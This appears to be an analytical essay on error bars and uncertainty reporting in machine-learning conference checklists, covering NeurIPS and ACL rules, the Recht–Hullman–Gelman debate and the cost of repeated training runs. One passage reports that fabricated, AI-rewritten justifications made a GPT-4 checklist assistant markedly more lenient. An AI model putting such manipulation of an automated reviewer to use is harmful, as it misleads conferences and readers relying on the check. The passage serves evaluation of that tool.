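| NeurIPS, 2026 | Authors: error bars, intervals or tests for the main claims, with their method and meaning | "No" is acceptable with a reason; desk rejection applies if the whole checklist is missing |
| ACL Rolling Review, current form | Authors: error bars; whether a score is from one run, an average or the best run; number of examples | "No" is acceptable with a reason; organisers can desk-reject for systematic failure to explain answers, or for misleading ones |
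| ICML, 2023 | Authors: error bars, for example across seeds | One factor for reviewers to consider |
| AISTATS, 2024 | Reviewers: whether statistical metrics support the results | The reviewer may give a lower rating |

AAAI, a conference covering all of artificial intelligence, has used a more demanding checklist than NeurIPS. Authors state whether they give the number of runs behind each result, whether they report variation or confidence as well as averages, and whether they judge improvements with an appropriate statistical test. They answer "yes" or "no", and can also answer "partial" to the question about tests. That question is stricter than the NeurIPS question, which authors can satisfy with error bars alone.

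None of these rules requires an interval. NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review have disclose-or-explain rules, and they enforce only the explanation.

### What papers report

Before NeurIPS had any checklist, its papers rarely contained the statistics that item 7 describes. In 2018 Franz Király, Bilal Mateen and Raphael Sonabend published a systematic review of papers from the 2017 conference. They looked for the steps needed to show that a supervised-learning method works, such as a comparison with earlier methods and a statement of uncertainty. Of the 121 eligible papers, 32% gave confidence intervals for performance and 3%, or about four papers, made a formal statistical comparison. None of the papers with intervals explained the calculation. The review covers one kind of paper at one conference and is too old to describe current practice, but it gives a baseline for measuring the checklists.

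The largest early study of a checklist, by Ian Magnusson, Noah Smith and Jesse Dodge in 2023, analysed 10,405 anonymous responses to the NLP Reproducibility Checklist, which ACL's conferences had introduced in 2020. It found signs that authors reported more after the checklist was introduced. *From Guidelines to Practice* (2026), a study of reproducibility in computational social science, states that such checklists have been associated with better reporting of several items, including summary statistics. However, the 2023 study relied on authors' own accounts, and it had no comparison group because conferences introduced the checklist for everyone at once.

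Magnusson and colleagues also found that submissions with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted. Because nobody assigned the answers at random, this doesn't show that answering "yes", or adding error bars, raises a paper's chances. A team with enough time and hardware to run an experiment five times probably also had time to improve the writing and try more baselines, and reviewers may have liked the paper for those reasons. Experienced groups may also write better papers and know better how to fill in forms. To test whether the reporting itself matters, a conference would need to run an experiment, such as showing reviewers two versions of the same paper, one with error bars and one without.

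More recent evidence makes it doubtful that checklists changed reporting much. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) tracks seven reproducibility details in empirical papers from five conferences between 2014 and 2024. For each detail at each conference, the study compares the yearly rise in the share of papers documenting that detail before and after the conference introduced a checklist. If checklists helped, the rise should usually have become steeper, but it did so in 15 of 35 cases. If steeper and less steep rises were equally likely, 15 or more steeper rises would occur by chance about 84% of the time. The exception was hardware, which papers described increasingly often at all five conferences after a checklist was introduced.

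This result weakens the case for crediting the checklists with better reporting just because it came after them, but it does not prove that they failed. Reporting was already changing before they arrived, and a share rising towards 100% has to slow down eventually. The 35 trends are also not independent, since many researchers submit to several of the conferences. The result covers seven details together, so it is weak evidence about error bars in particular.

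Published checklists allow outsiders to study the answers for a whole conference. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) covers all 3,124 papers and checklists from EMNLP 2025, including 1,809 from the main track. It counts the answers, grades the justifications for "yes" and "no", and checks for answers that contradict each other. Compliance was higher on the questions about reproducibility than on those about ethics and social impact. The section on computational experiments, which includes the question on error bars, was among the sections with the highest compliance, while compliance was far lower in the section on human annotators and participants.

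High compliance on the form could mean that authors report error bars more often, or that "yes" is an easy answer. The EMNLP study cannot distinguish between these explanations because it concentrates on the checklists. Researchers have counted intervals in medical imaging papers directly, but no large audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to have checked general machine-learning papers against their checklist answers about error bars.

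Two people could carry out such an audit, because NeurIPS and EMNLP now publish the answers with the papers. They could take a random sample of 400 papers whose authors answered "yes" and check each for a labelled error bar on its main result. If 20% lacked one, the 95% interval for that share would be plus or minus 3.9 percentage points. That would be precise enough to show whether the main problem is authors who openly decline to report uncertainty or authors who wrongly believe, or pretend, that they have reported it. A stricter rule would help with the first group, but a conference would have to check the answers to deal with the second.

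### The 2024 trial of a checklist assistant

In 2024, NeurIPS tested a tool for checking authors' checklist answers, which Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) describe in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*. Authors could volunteer to use it before submitting their papers. For each question, the tool gave GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, the authors' answer and justification, the official guidance and the text of the paper. GPT-4 then wrote a list of suggestions and gave a score of 1 for no problems, 0.5 for minor ones or 0 for critical ones. Only the authors saw the results, so the tool could not influence the reviews.

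The team received 234 submissions, and 78 people answered a survey afterwards. Over 70% of them found the assistant useful, and about as many intended to revise their paper or checklist. About 35 described specific changes they would make. The model usually gave four to six suggestions per question. In one example, authors had answered "yes" to a question on whether they credited existing software and stated its licence. They had cited the software but not mentioned the licence terms, and the model flagged the omission. In 40 instances authors submitted the same paper twice, and the second version tended to have much longer justifications. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that authors may have added content in response, though longer justifications do not necessarily mean a better paper.

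Of the 52 people who commented on problems, 20 mentioned inaccuracy and 14 excessive strictness. Another published example suggests what that strictness looked like. The paper had no theory, so its authors marked the question on mathematical proofs as not applicable. The model's output confirmed that answer but still recommended stating the assumptions behind the paper's statistical models.

These figures measure how satisfied authors were, not how often the tool was wrong. To measure its accuracy on item 7, statisticians would have to judge the same papers and compare their assessments with the model's output. The respondents had also volunteered twice, first to use the tool and then to answer the survey. Even if they had been a random sample, a share of 70% among 78 people has a 95% interval of about plus or minus 10 points.

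Parts of the design made error bars especially hard to check. The program converted each paper to plain text, which probably removed bars drawn in a chart, so the model had to rely on the caption. The program used only the first 15,000 words of very long papers, so it could have missed supporting evidence in an appendix, where NeurIPS lets authors put it. The team also ran the model only once per question, on a setting that makes its answers partly random, so the same paper might have received a different score on a second run.

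The team also tested whether a dishonest author could fool the assistant. They used AI to rewrite the justifications and found that the model's assessments became significantly more lenient, even when the new justifications were fabricated. A conference could reduce this problem by having the model search the paper before giving it the author's answer. But authors could then add a false statement to the paper itself, such as "error bars show the standard deviation over five seeds".

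### Whether software could enforce a rule

Language models have improved greatly since GPT-4, so the complaints from 2024 are a poor guide to how often a current model would misread a paper. Software can now realistically find the number of test items, the number of runs and the label on an error bar. It can also easily check some of the arithmetic. If a paper reports 90% accuracy for one model on 1,000 independent items with a standard error of 0.1 points, a program can calculate that the binomial formula gives 0.95 points and prompt the authors to explain the difference. It can also flag a score of 83% from a single run on 50 questions marked right or wrong, because every possible score is a multiple of 2%.

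Even a small error rate would cause trouble at a large conference. If 80% of the 30,709 submissions to NeurIPS in 2026 had met a reporting rule, a program that wrongly flagged 5% of compliant papers would have flagged about 1,230 of them. If three people checked every flagged paper, as at ICLR for suspicious references, these false alarms alone would require almost 3,700 readings. Software is therefore better suited to warning authors before the deadline, when they can dismiss a mistaken warning in a few minutes, than to deciding on desk rejections.

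Readers also cannot tell from a paper whether its experiments took place. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) makes this objection to the NeurIPS checklist and to the 2024 assistant. The assistant could check whether a paper claimed to report error bars, but not whether they came from real runs. A longer checklist does not help, since someone who invented the results can complete it just as easily.

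Checking the runs means repeating them, or at least inspecting the code and its output. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with AI agents. The agents tried to reproduce 133 results from conference papers, and the organisers told the papers' authors about the problems found. The agents ran 48 of the experiments and failed to run the other 85. They judged that 68 of those failures required no action from the authors. Three of the 48 successful runs did require action because the output was incomplete or did not match the paper.

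The most common obstacle was a lack of time or computing resources, which prevented a full reproduction of 68 results, just over half of the total. Checking uncertainty across seeds would require more resources, because an auditor without the original logs would have to train the model several times to verify a standard deviation from five training runs. Auditors are least likely to be able to repeat the experiments that researchers say they lacked the resources to run more than once.

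## The 2025 dispute over whether error bars should be required

In July 2025 Ben Recht, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, saw NeurIPS reviewers on social media dismayed that their assigned papers lacked proper error bars. He responded with *standard error of what now*, the essay on the checklist quoted in the previous section. It led to an exchange with Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, and Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, which continued on their blogs into August. All three disliked the NeurIPS checklist, and none of them proposed making intervals compulsory. They disagreed about how much would be lost if authors reported no uncertainty.

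### How the exchange went

By Recht's count, the checklist had grown to 3,800 words, twice its original length, with three times as many items. NeurIPS had called the checklist experimental but had no control group, and Recht had seen no explanation of why, or whether, the statistical guidance improved the papers. Recht did not mind the single question of 2021, because it is worth checking that a program that makes random choices gives a stable result. Recht objected to the later guidance on topics such as normal approximations, from a conference that does not require authors to release their code. Recht also saw no use for error bars on very small benchmarks such as AIME, a mathematics exam with 15 problems, because a reader can look at the answers and a machine that solves even one of the problems is interesting.

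Hullman's post *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (2025) discussed an article by the statistician Weijie Su, who argued that the evaluation of language models needs sounder statistics if the field is to avoid something like the replication crisis in social science. At the end of the post, Hullman wondered why others called attempts to encourage better reporting "a weird obsession with statistics".

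In the comments, Anoneuoid predicted that all progress would stop if significance testing took hold. Hullman replied that error bars would matter less if papers claimed only to have found a few settings where a method beat its rivals. In practice, papers imply that the method is superior and should replace earlier ones. Hullman accepted that cherry-picked results come to light more readily in machine learning than in social science, because later researchers try to reproduce the work, but did not see why this excused authors from presenting uncertainty. Hullman also asked what would tone down the hype if better reporting was not part of the answer.

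In a second post, Recht proposed requiring open code, open data and open models instead. Recht also endorsed several of Anoneuoid's points, including that mandatory significance testing stifles progress and that systematic errors matter more than sampling errors. Recht further argued that researchers built machine learning largely without classical inferential statistics, and would have built nothing if they had followed its guidelines.

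Gelman's view appeared first as a comment and then, on 18 August, as a post, *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes* (Gelman, 2025). Gelman found Recht's resistance to bureaucracy reasonable and compared it with his own view that preregistration (publishing an analysis plan before collecting the data) is valuable but should not be required. He called the NeurIPS checklist "absolutely nuts" and obsessed with significance and error bars. But he disagreed with Recht that statistics was "a bunch of arbitrary rules", and thought language models would probably benefit from new statistical ideas even if they could succeed without them. Gelman added that authors who dislike the rules can publish elsewhere, for instance at ICML, but this may not free them from such rules, since ICML also asked about error bars in 2023.

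In the comments under Gelman's post, Hullman objected that Recht's follow-up had treated the original post as a call for more rules like those at NeurIPS. The objection seems fair, since Hullman had already written that significance testing was obviously not the answer.

### Significance tests and standard errors

Anoneuoid asked why anyone would test whether two models perform exactly the same on a benchmark, when everyone knows that they differ. This is a good objection to significance tests. Suppose a new model scores 80.2% and an old one 80.0%, each on its own million questions. The standard error of the difference is 0.06 points, so the gain is highly significant, though hardly anyone would care about 0.2 points. Now suppose another new model scores 85% and the old one 80%, each on 200 questions. This gain is not significant, because chance alone would produce a difference at least as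 large about 19% of the time. Someone who saw only the two test results would therefore drop the more promising model. The 95% interval for its gain is 5 plus or minus 7.4 points, which includes a gain of 12 points as well as a small loss.

The objection does not apply to a paper that reports its standard errors and the number of test items. Those numbers involve no hypothesis of exact equality and no threshold, and a reader who thinks sampling error is unimportant can ignore them. Many people who reject significance tests still want uncertainty reported. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, cites the well-known problems with such tests and recommends Bayesian methods instead. Gelman has remarked that there are solid statistical reasons to be uninterested in the endpoints of a confidence interval. That view is also compatible with reporting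 a standard error.

Recht objects more broadly that classical statistics, including error bars, has nothing to offer the field. But this objection does not seem to extend to the mildest rule that Steinbach and colleagues suggested, under which authors state how many items they tested. Recht also approved of asking about variation between runs, which takes far more work to measure.

Reviewers may treat any interval as a significance test. A reviewer who rejects a paper because its interval of 5 ± 7.4 includes zero has in effect run one. On a related point, *the easygoing relationship between computer scientists and null hypothesis significance testing* (Hullman, 2022) describes Hullman telling computer science colleagues that the difference between a significant and a non-significant result may not itself be significant, and rarely feeling that anyone was convinced it could affect their own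 research. A conference that required standard errors would therefore also have to tell reviewers that a wide interval is a reason to narrow the claim but not, by itself, to reject the paper. The NeurIPS question does not help, because it mentions error bars and "statistical significance" in the same sentence.

### Systematic error and the 15-question exam

Recht and Anoneuoid are right that systematic error is often larger than sampling error. *Warning* (Drummond and Japkowicz, 2010), a paper on the field's testing habits, gives an example. Splice, a benchmark of DNA sequences, has equal numbers of positive and negative examples, while in real DNA the ratio is more like 1 to 20. If a classifier flags 95% of the positives and wrongly flags 10% of the negatives, about 90% of the sequences it flags on the benchmark are true positives, but in real DNA only about 32% would be. A benchmark a hundred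 times larger would give a much narrower interval around 90% without making it any less misleading.

Selection causes a similar problem. *The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) compares errors in psychology and machine learning. Psychologists search, often without realising it, for an analysis that gives a significant result, while machine-learning researchers search for a setup that beats the state of the art. Researchers often do not report how many models they trained before the one in the paper, so a score alone tends to show the best case instead of the expected one. If a team tries ten equally good variants, each with an independent standard error of 1 point, the best score will on average be 1.5 points too high. The winner's error bar does not show this bias, so a reader would also need to know that the team tried ten variants.

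Anoneuoid concluded that error bars give a "facade of rigor" while leaving out most of the uncertainty. Hullman and colleagues similarly worry that researchers will borrow a method from another field and assume their work is rigorous because "now we do statistical testing". These concerns are a good reason to label an interval with the sources of variation it covers, but a weaker reason to omit it, because computing a simple interval takes little time away from looking for leaked test data or badly tuned baselines.

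A standard error can also help people find systematic errors. Suppose a paper reports 80% on 1,000 questions, and a second team writes 1,000 questions of the same kind and measures 70%. The gap is more than five times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it and the second team should look for a cause, such as leaked questions. If each team had used 15 questions and counted 12 and 10 right answers, the gap would be 13 points with a standard error of 16, which would give the second team no reason to look for a cause. Readers can use the number of questions to tell whether a gap is worth investigating.

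This also limits Recht's advice to read the answers. One correct solution to a hard problem shows, without an error bar, that a model can solve such a problem, provided that it did not memorise the solution. But the claim that model A is better than model B because A got 12 right and B got 10 is about problems outside the exam, and reading all 30 answers will not settle it. Reading them is still worthwhile, since it may show that B's failures were all formatting mistakes. Readers can do this only if authors publish the answers. A rule requiring that would also let readers count how many problems each model solved that the other did not, which they need for a paired comparison.

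### Whether a rule would have held back progress

Recht's historical claim is the hardest to test, because nobody can rerun the field's history with a different rule. Machine learning also did not develop entirely without such rules. Drummond (2006), in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)*, wrote that a paper at a major conference or journal typically had to contain many tables of results, "concluding with a statistical test". Drummond and Japkowicz likewise reported that researchers often considered tests essential for publication.

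*Warning* is a debate between two voices, written by authors who disagreed with each other, although it is sometimes cited for the case against statistics. The voice called "Reform" sounds much like Recht. It argues that a compulsory test replaces judgment with a poorly understood procedure, that physics and chemistry make little use of such tests, and that most research is exploratory and should be published as such. The voice called "Revision" wants researchers to learn more statistics and choose a test to suit each case. It warns that reviewers don't have enough time to rely on their own interpretation of results. Fifteen years before Recht offered open code in place of statistics, Revision also wanted every paper to include its algorithms and data, as part of the argument for doing the statistics properly.

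Both critics thought that testing had become a ritual, and that readers and reviewers were not critical enough of papers that followed the standard procedure. This is evidence that an informal requirement can go wrong. It does not show that the requirement slowed the field, and the growth of deep learning in the following decade had other obvious causes, such as faster hardware and larger datasets.

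The history of test sets gives Recht better support. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, on the website of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes that history. It is by Moritz Hardt, who has also written a history of the subject with Recht. According to statistical theory, researchers should have kept test sets locked away. Instead, they put the test sets online and tuned their models against them for years, and the benchmarks still worked. Models that ranked higher on ImageNet usually ranked higher on other collections too, even one built to be as different as possible. A conference that had enforced the textbook rule in 2010 might well have done harm.

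But that rule restricts what researchers may do with the data, whereas a reporting rule only adds numbers to the paper. Hardt also attributes the success mostly to "sheer luck" and doubts that it will last. Benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking are less stable, and adding a few weak models can reorder the best ones.

A reporting rule need not have blocked discoveries with large effects, because a paper could have met the rule with one extra line. *Lecture 07* (2025), a set of notes on a talk by Sida Wang, points out that a 10% improvement on ImageNet left no doubt about statistical significance, while many later papers report gains of a few percent on much smaller benchmarks. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, a rise from 74% to 84% is about 39 times its standard error.

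Small improvements are a harder case. On 10,000 test images, a real improvement from 90.0% to 90.3% is less than one standard error, but ten of that size would add up to 3 points, or more than seven standard errors. A conference that required statistical significance would have rejected all ten papers, and the field might have lost the 3 points. If it had required papers only to report the standard error, it could have published them with more modest claims. So Recht's argument is a strong objection to requiring significance but a weak one to requiring standard errors.

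The argument also relies on the ideas that survived. Recht lists larger networks, the Adam training algorithm and attention as advances that came from intuition, but many other intuitive ideas led nowhere. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 107 survey papers from across the field and found that advances often disappear under scrutiny or apply less widely than researchers hoped. The field can progress quickly and still waste a lot of effort on such results. Nobody seems to have measured how much of that waste error bars would have prevented.

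### Open code as the only mandate

Recht's alternative has advantages. With the code and data, a reader can find a leak between training and test sets or try the method on their own problem. Recht credits machine learning's rapid progress to shared data, code that anyone can run, and open competition. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, also names shared datasets and released code among the things that have kept exploratory research disciplined.

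Whether openness can replace reported uncertainty depends on what authors release and what the reader can afford to run.

| What authors release | What uncertainty a reader can estimate | What the reader has to run |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to every test item | Sampling error of the score, and of differences from other models with published answers | A short calculation |
| The trained model and test data | The same, and variation in the model's answers if they are partly random | The model on every test item |
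| The training code and all the data | Also variation between seeds | Several complete training runs |
| Code that queries a company's closed model | Sampling error, and variation in the answers | Paid queries, which may give different results after an update |

For sampling error, Recht's mandate could work better than a required error bar, because readers could compute whatever interval they preferred. It would often fail for variation between seeds, because readers, like conference auditors, would have to repeat the training. If one run takes 1,000 hours on a graphics processor, ten groups of readers who each want the spread over five seeds will use 50,000 hours in total to compute a number the authors may already have had. Running the released code once with the original seed would not help, since at best it reproduces the same lucky or unlucky score. Hullman and colleagues note that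 many researchers cannot even attempt some replications because the models are so large.

Readers also may not check a result even when they could. Schaeffer (2026), one of the critics who tried to correct the record, found errors in the evaluation of an ICLR 2025 paper on min-p sampling, a method of choosing the next word in a language model's output. The paper had been selected for an oral presentation, and by Schaeffer's account a NeurIPS Best Paper later in 2025 relied on the method to reach a faulty conclusion. Another ICLR oral repeated the mistakes in 2026. A required error bar would not necessarily have exposed these errors, but the case is evidence against the idea that bad results get corrected because anyone can try the method.

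A strict openness rule would also exclude papers that a reporting rule would not. Recht thinks NeurIPS does not require code because companies supply many of its papers and much of its money, and he would accept losing some of those papers. He mentions a warning from the researcher David Pfau that companies are moving towards not publishing at all. A company that will not release its model can still report the number of test items and the spread over its runs, which may be the only clues outside readers have to how reliable the result is. In *Benchmarking Culture* (2026), Recht observes that OpenAI announced GPT-4 with a press release formatted like a paper, and argues that people will judge generative AI by what they are willing to pay for. If so, neither kind of conference rule will have much effect on the best-known systems.

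### Evidence for any of the mandates

Recht is right to ask for evidence that the rules improve papers. Earlier checklists have a poor record, as the comparison of reporting trends before and after their introduction showed. But Recht's own mandate to share code and data needs the same kind of evidence. Machine learning has thrived on such sharing, but researchers mostly did it by choice, so its success is little guide to what would happen if conferences rejected everyone who did not share. Recht also seems unsure how firm the rule should be, calling it a "requirement" in one place and a matter of "stronger norms" in another.

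By 2026 Hullman had moved closer to Recht's position on requiring error bars, but still cared about what claims the evidence can support. In *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (Hullman, 2026), a post about automated reviewing, Hullman doubts that anyone can predict what would happen if machine learning suddenly required statistical significance. Once a check becomes part of reviewing, authors put their effort into passing it and have less left for theory or exploration, which are harder for reviewers to measure.

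The paper behind that post distinguishes two kinds of check. An integrity check tests whether the work is as described, for instance whether the code reproduces the reported results. An epistemic filter uses a signal such as significance or replicability to judge how good the science is. Hullman cautiously accepts integrity checks but objects to using epistemic filters without stating the assumptions behind them. Requiring papers to state the number of test items seems to be an integrity check, since it only makes the result easier to interpret. Rejecting papers whose intervals include zero would be an epistemic filter.

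To show how much depends on the assumptions, Hullman used a statistical model fitted to psychology studies to compare a reviewer who knew whether a result was significant with one who had only background knowledge. Knowing about significance helped in judging whether the effect was large relative to the noise, but not whether it had the right sign. Results from psychology may not carry over to benchmarks, but they are still relevant to a conference's choice of rule, because whether model A is better than model B depends on the sign of the difference between them.

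Hullman wants anyone who proposes such a check to state what it detects, what that is supposed to indicate and what the reviewer should do about it. An uncertainty rule could, for example, require authors to report the standard error of the difference between two models. This would indicate whether the ranking would hold on new test items, and reviewers would respond to a large standard error by asking for a narrower claim. NeurIPS has specified the first part in detail, but its guidance on error bars does not tell reviewers what to conclude from a wide one.

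## Repeated training runs and what a requirement would cost

Authors have to train a model again to find out how much its score varies between training runs, and for a large model this can cost more than the rest of the project. That cost is the strongest practical objection to a strict rule, and NeurIPS accepts it as a reason for leaving out error bars.

### What one run can show

An interval from one run's test items covers the trained model but not the training method. That may be all a user of the model needs, but it is not enough for comparing methods. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes comparing training recipes by their scores alone and later realising that this amounted to assuming the noise was zero.

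*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), with ten seeds for each size. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds. Two of the ten largest models were outliers, and only those two had sudden spikes in their training error. A team with one run can check its log for such spikes, although their absence doesn't guarantee a typical result.

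The risk of relying on one run differs widely between tasks. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports results for language models fine-tuned (trained further on a particular task) with five seeds. The variances it gives correspond to a standard deviation of about 4.3 points for judging whether one sentence follows from another, but only 0.26 points for spotting duplicate questions. More training data does not always reduce the variance. In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated small regression experiments 50 times with newly drawn training sets, and for some methods the variance peaked at intermediate training sizes. At the worst peak, a single run had a 5.9% chance of landing within 10% of the average.

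### How many runs a comparison needs

In 2021, Bouthillier and colleagues also measured how much results vary because of tuning, the search for good settings such as the learning rate. They repeated the search 20 times with each of three search methods, keeping the other random choices fixed. On average, tuning caused about as much variation as changing the model's initial weights. The total variation was about as large as a typical published improvement.

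An ideal comparison would therefore tune the model afresh for every run. A hundred such runs took 1,070 hours. Tuning once and reusing the settings for a hundred runs took 21 hours, which is 51 times cheaper. The whole saving comes from the tuning, since both versions have the same number of final runs. But the cheaper runs share whatever luck the one search had, so their scores are correlated. If σ² is the variance of one run and ρ is the correlation between runs, the average of k runs has

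variance = σ²/k + ρσ²(k − 1)/k.

When the results of training runs are correlated, averaging more of them does not reduce the variance to zero. With a correlation of 0.1, an unlimited number of runs is only as precise as ten independent ones. In experiments by Bouthillier and colleagues, a hundred runs that changed only the initial settings were worth at most about two ideal runs. Changing everything except the tuning, including the split of the data, made a hundred runs worth between two and a hundred ideal ones, for the same amount of computing. A rule that requires only "several seeds" could therefore produce the least informative kind of repetition. It should require authors to vary as much as they can from run to run.

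To decide whether method A is better than method B, Bouthillier and colleagues pair the runs and count how often A wins. The confidence interval for A's share of wins must lie entirely above 50% and extend above 75%, though A's true share may be lower than 75%. In simulations, comparing one run of each method detected improvements that weren't real about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of the meaningful ones. The paired criterion, with 50 runs, reduced these rates to about 5% and 30%.

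If method A truly beats method B 75% of the time, keeping the risk of missing this to 5% takes 29 runs of each. Accepting a 20% risk lowers the number to 17. If both methods' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, a 75% win rate corresponds to a gap of about one standard deviation between their means, and detecting a smaller gap takes more runs.

The problem is worse in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, because results tend to vary more. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined a benchmark of 26 Atari video games on which most papers had reported three or five runs. They trained five well-known algorithms 100 times on every game, then repeatedly drew small sets of runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. Some published scores were far from the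 expected value, and DER appeared to be better than OTR, although the published scores had ranked them the other way. On a benchmark of simulated robots, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones their papers claimed to have beaten.

The usual summary was the median score across games, and a reliable confidence interval for it took 50 to 100 runs. Few groups could do that many, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for ways to get more out of a handful of runs. Their stratified bootstrap resamples runs separately within each game and recomputes the overall score, so ten runs on each of 26 games supply 260 scores. They also replaced the median with the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, which has a much narrower interval. The intervals were accurate with ten runs but too narrow with three.

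With only three runs on a single task, a plain bootstrap interval for the mean is too narrow because it cannot extend beyond the smallest and largest values. If the variation is symmetric, there is a 25% chance that all three values fall on the same side of the true mean, so an interval labelled 95% covers it only 75% of the time. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) offers a bootstrap protocol for about three paired runs. A conference that accepts so few runs should at least ask authors how they corrected for the low coverage.

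Studies from 2026 confirm that reinforcement learning needs many runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), about using it to improve language models, measured a standard deviation of about 5 points between seeds. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of Δ points at the 5% level, each method needs about

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/Δ²

runs. That is 16 runs for a 5-point gain and 99 for a 2-point gain. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares agents with and without memory, detecting a 5-point gap takes 43 seeds. Evaluating every trained agent three times instead of once lowers this only to 36, because most of the variation is between training runs.

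Knopov and Shvai (2026) show in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* how much the number of runs needed depends on the task. They consider claims that two methods perform equally well, which researchers often base on a non-significant difference between two or three runs. On three language tasks with the same basic training recipe, the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.2 to 6.1 points. To have an 80% chance of showing that two equally good methods are within one point of each other, researchers would need about five runs of each method on the easier tasks and 636 on the hardest.

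They recommend running a pilot of four to six runs per method to estimate the spread, then calculating how many runs the real experiment needs. But when they tried five-run pilots on a collection of 1,000 trained image classifiers, the calculation gave too few runs for two-thirds of the pilots, partly because small pilots usually missed the rare bad runs. Using a cautious upper estimate of the spread mostly fixed this, but raised the average total from 77 runs to 121 for a one-point margin.

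A mean and standard deviation can also hide how the scores are distributed. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a study of training AI agents to use a computer, about 40% of the runs on the hardest task scored near 9% and the rest near 80%. The average was just over 50%, but no run scored close to that. With only three runs, there would have been about a 28% chance that all three landed in the same group and the split went unnoticed. A rule should therefore require papers to report the score of every run, which takes no additional training.

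### When the test set causes the variation

More seeds are not always the best use of computing time. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2024) trained the same network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the seed. After full training, accuracy averaged 94.42% with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and some runs differed by more than a point. Jordan divided the 10,000 test photographs into two halves. The runs in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other, so their lead came mostly from happening to get those particular photographs right. Jordan estimated that accuracy on all photographs of this kind varied between runs by only about 0.03 points, and found a similarly small figure for ImageNet.

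For a classifier this stable, the interval from one run's test items covers nearly all of the uncertainty about the training method, provided the training data stay the same. Jordan's figures give a standard error of 0.23 points for one run's accuracy. Averaging five runs reduces it to 0.19, and no number of runs would reduce it below 0.18, because every run is tested on the same 10,000 photographs. A rule requiring five seeds would therefore require five times as much training to reduce the standard error by less than a fifth.

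Repeated training runs could even mislead readers. If the author computed the standard error only from the spread across the five runs, the paper would report 0.07 points, about a third of the true standard error. The extra runs help more in a paired comparison of two methods, where they reduce seed noise from 0.21 to 0.09 points. A conference should still require the interval computed from the test items, even when a paper reports many seeds.

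Jordan found two exceptions. Across 1,000 runs of fine-tuning BERT-large, a language model, accuracy varied by 2.24 points on the test set and by an estimated 2.08 points on new data, so some seeds did produce better models than others. With the smaller BERT-base, the figures were 0.80 and 0.21. Variation was also much larger when the test photographs came from a different source than the training photographs. Many papers report results for fine-tuned models or tests on unfamiliar data, so a rule can't assume that seeds don't matter.

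Authors also cannot reliably tell from one run whether their method is stable across runs. For tasks with two classes, Jordan derived a formula that uses a single run to estimate the variance between runs on a test set of n items as the error rate divided by 2n. The formula assumes that models from different runs are equally good on new data, so it would not reveal an unstable method like BERT-large fine-tuning.

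Evidence is mixed on how much language models trained from scratch vary between runs. The models that van der Wal and colleagues trained were mostly stable, but *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that the benchmark accuracy of 1.3-billion-parameter models varied greatly across eight seeds, even when the data order stayed the same. Small benchmarks may explain part of this variation, as van der Wal and colleagues suspected for their own gender-bias tests. Until someone separates the effect of small benchmarks from the effect of the seed in larger models, it is hard to justify either requiring everyone to repeat runs or assuming that one run is enough.

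### What five runs cost

The table compares one run with five for three experiments. It assumes that a graphics processor costs $2 an hour and the small classifier trains in half an hour. For the language models, it uses the common estimate of six training operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) and assumes that each processor performs 400 trillion operations a second.

| Experiment | One run | Five runs |
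|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 0.5 processor-hours, $1 | 2.5 processor-hours, $5 |
| Language model, 7 billion parameters, 210 billion tokens | 6,100 processor-hours, $12,000 | 31,000 processor-hours, $61,000 |
| Language model, 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 4.4 million processor-hours, $9 million | 22 million processor-hours, $44 million |

A paper that compares two methods has to pay twice these amounts. For the small classifier, four more runs add only about 2% to the bill if the team has already done 200 tuning trials, as Bouthillier and colleagues did. Teams usually tune a very large model at smaller sizes and train the full version once, so five full runs would nearly quintuple the cost. The 7-billion-parameter model falls in between. Van der Wal and colleagues mention a 2024 project that trained ten of them, so repetition at this size is possible but well beyond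 many university budgets. Reinforcement learning can also take a lot of computing even without a large model. Agarwal and colleagues cite more than 1,000 processor-days for five runs on the full set of Atari games.

The first few extra runs improve the estimate most. If s is the standard deviation between runs, the 95% interval for the mean is ±9.0s with two runs, ±2.5s with three, ±1.2s with five and ±0.7s with ten. Krishnamachari advises students to treat ten seeds as a practical minimum. Five runs would often be too few to settle a comparison. With the 5-point spread in *What Broke & Why*, the interval for the difference between two methods with five runs each is about ±7.3 points, so a 2-point gain would remain undecided, but readers would at least know that.

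### What a rule could accept when authors cannot repeat the training

Some authors repeat training runs only at a smaller size. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) calls repeating every size prohibitively expensive, so it trained four versions of a language model with three seeds each in a small setting. The new design beat all three alternatives at p < 0.005. This is good evidence for the small models but weaker evidence for the large ones. In *PolyPythias*, both outliers were among the largest models, so a team that repeated only the smaller sizes would have missed them.

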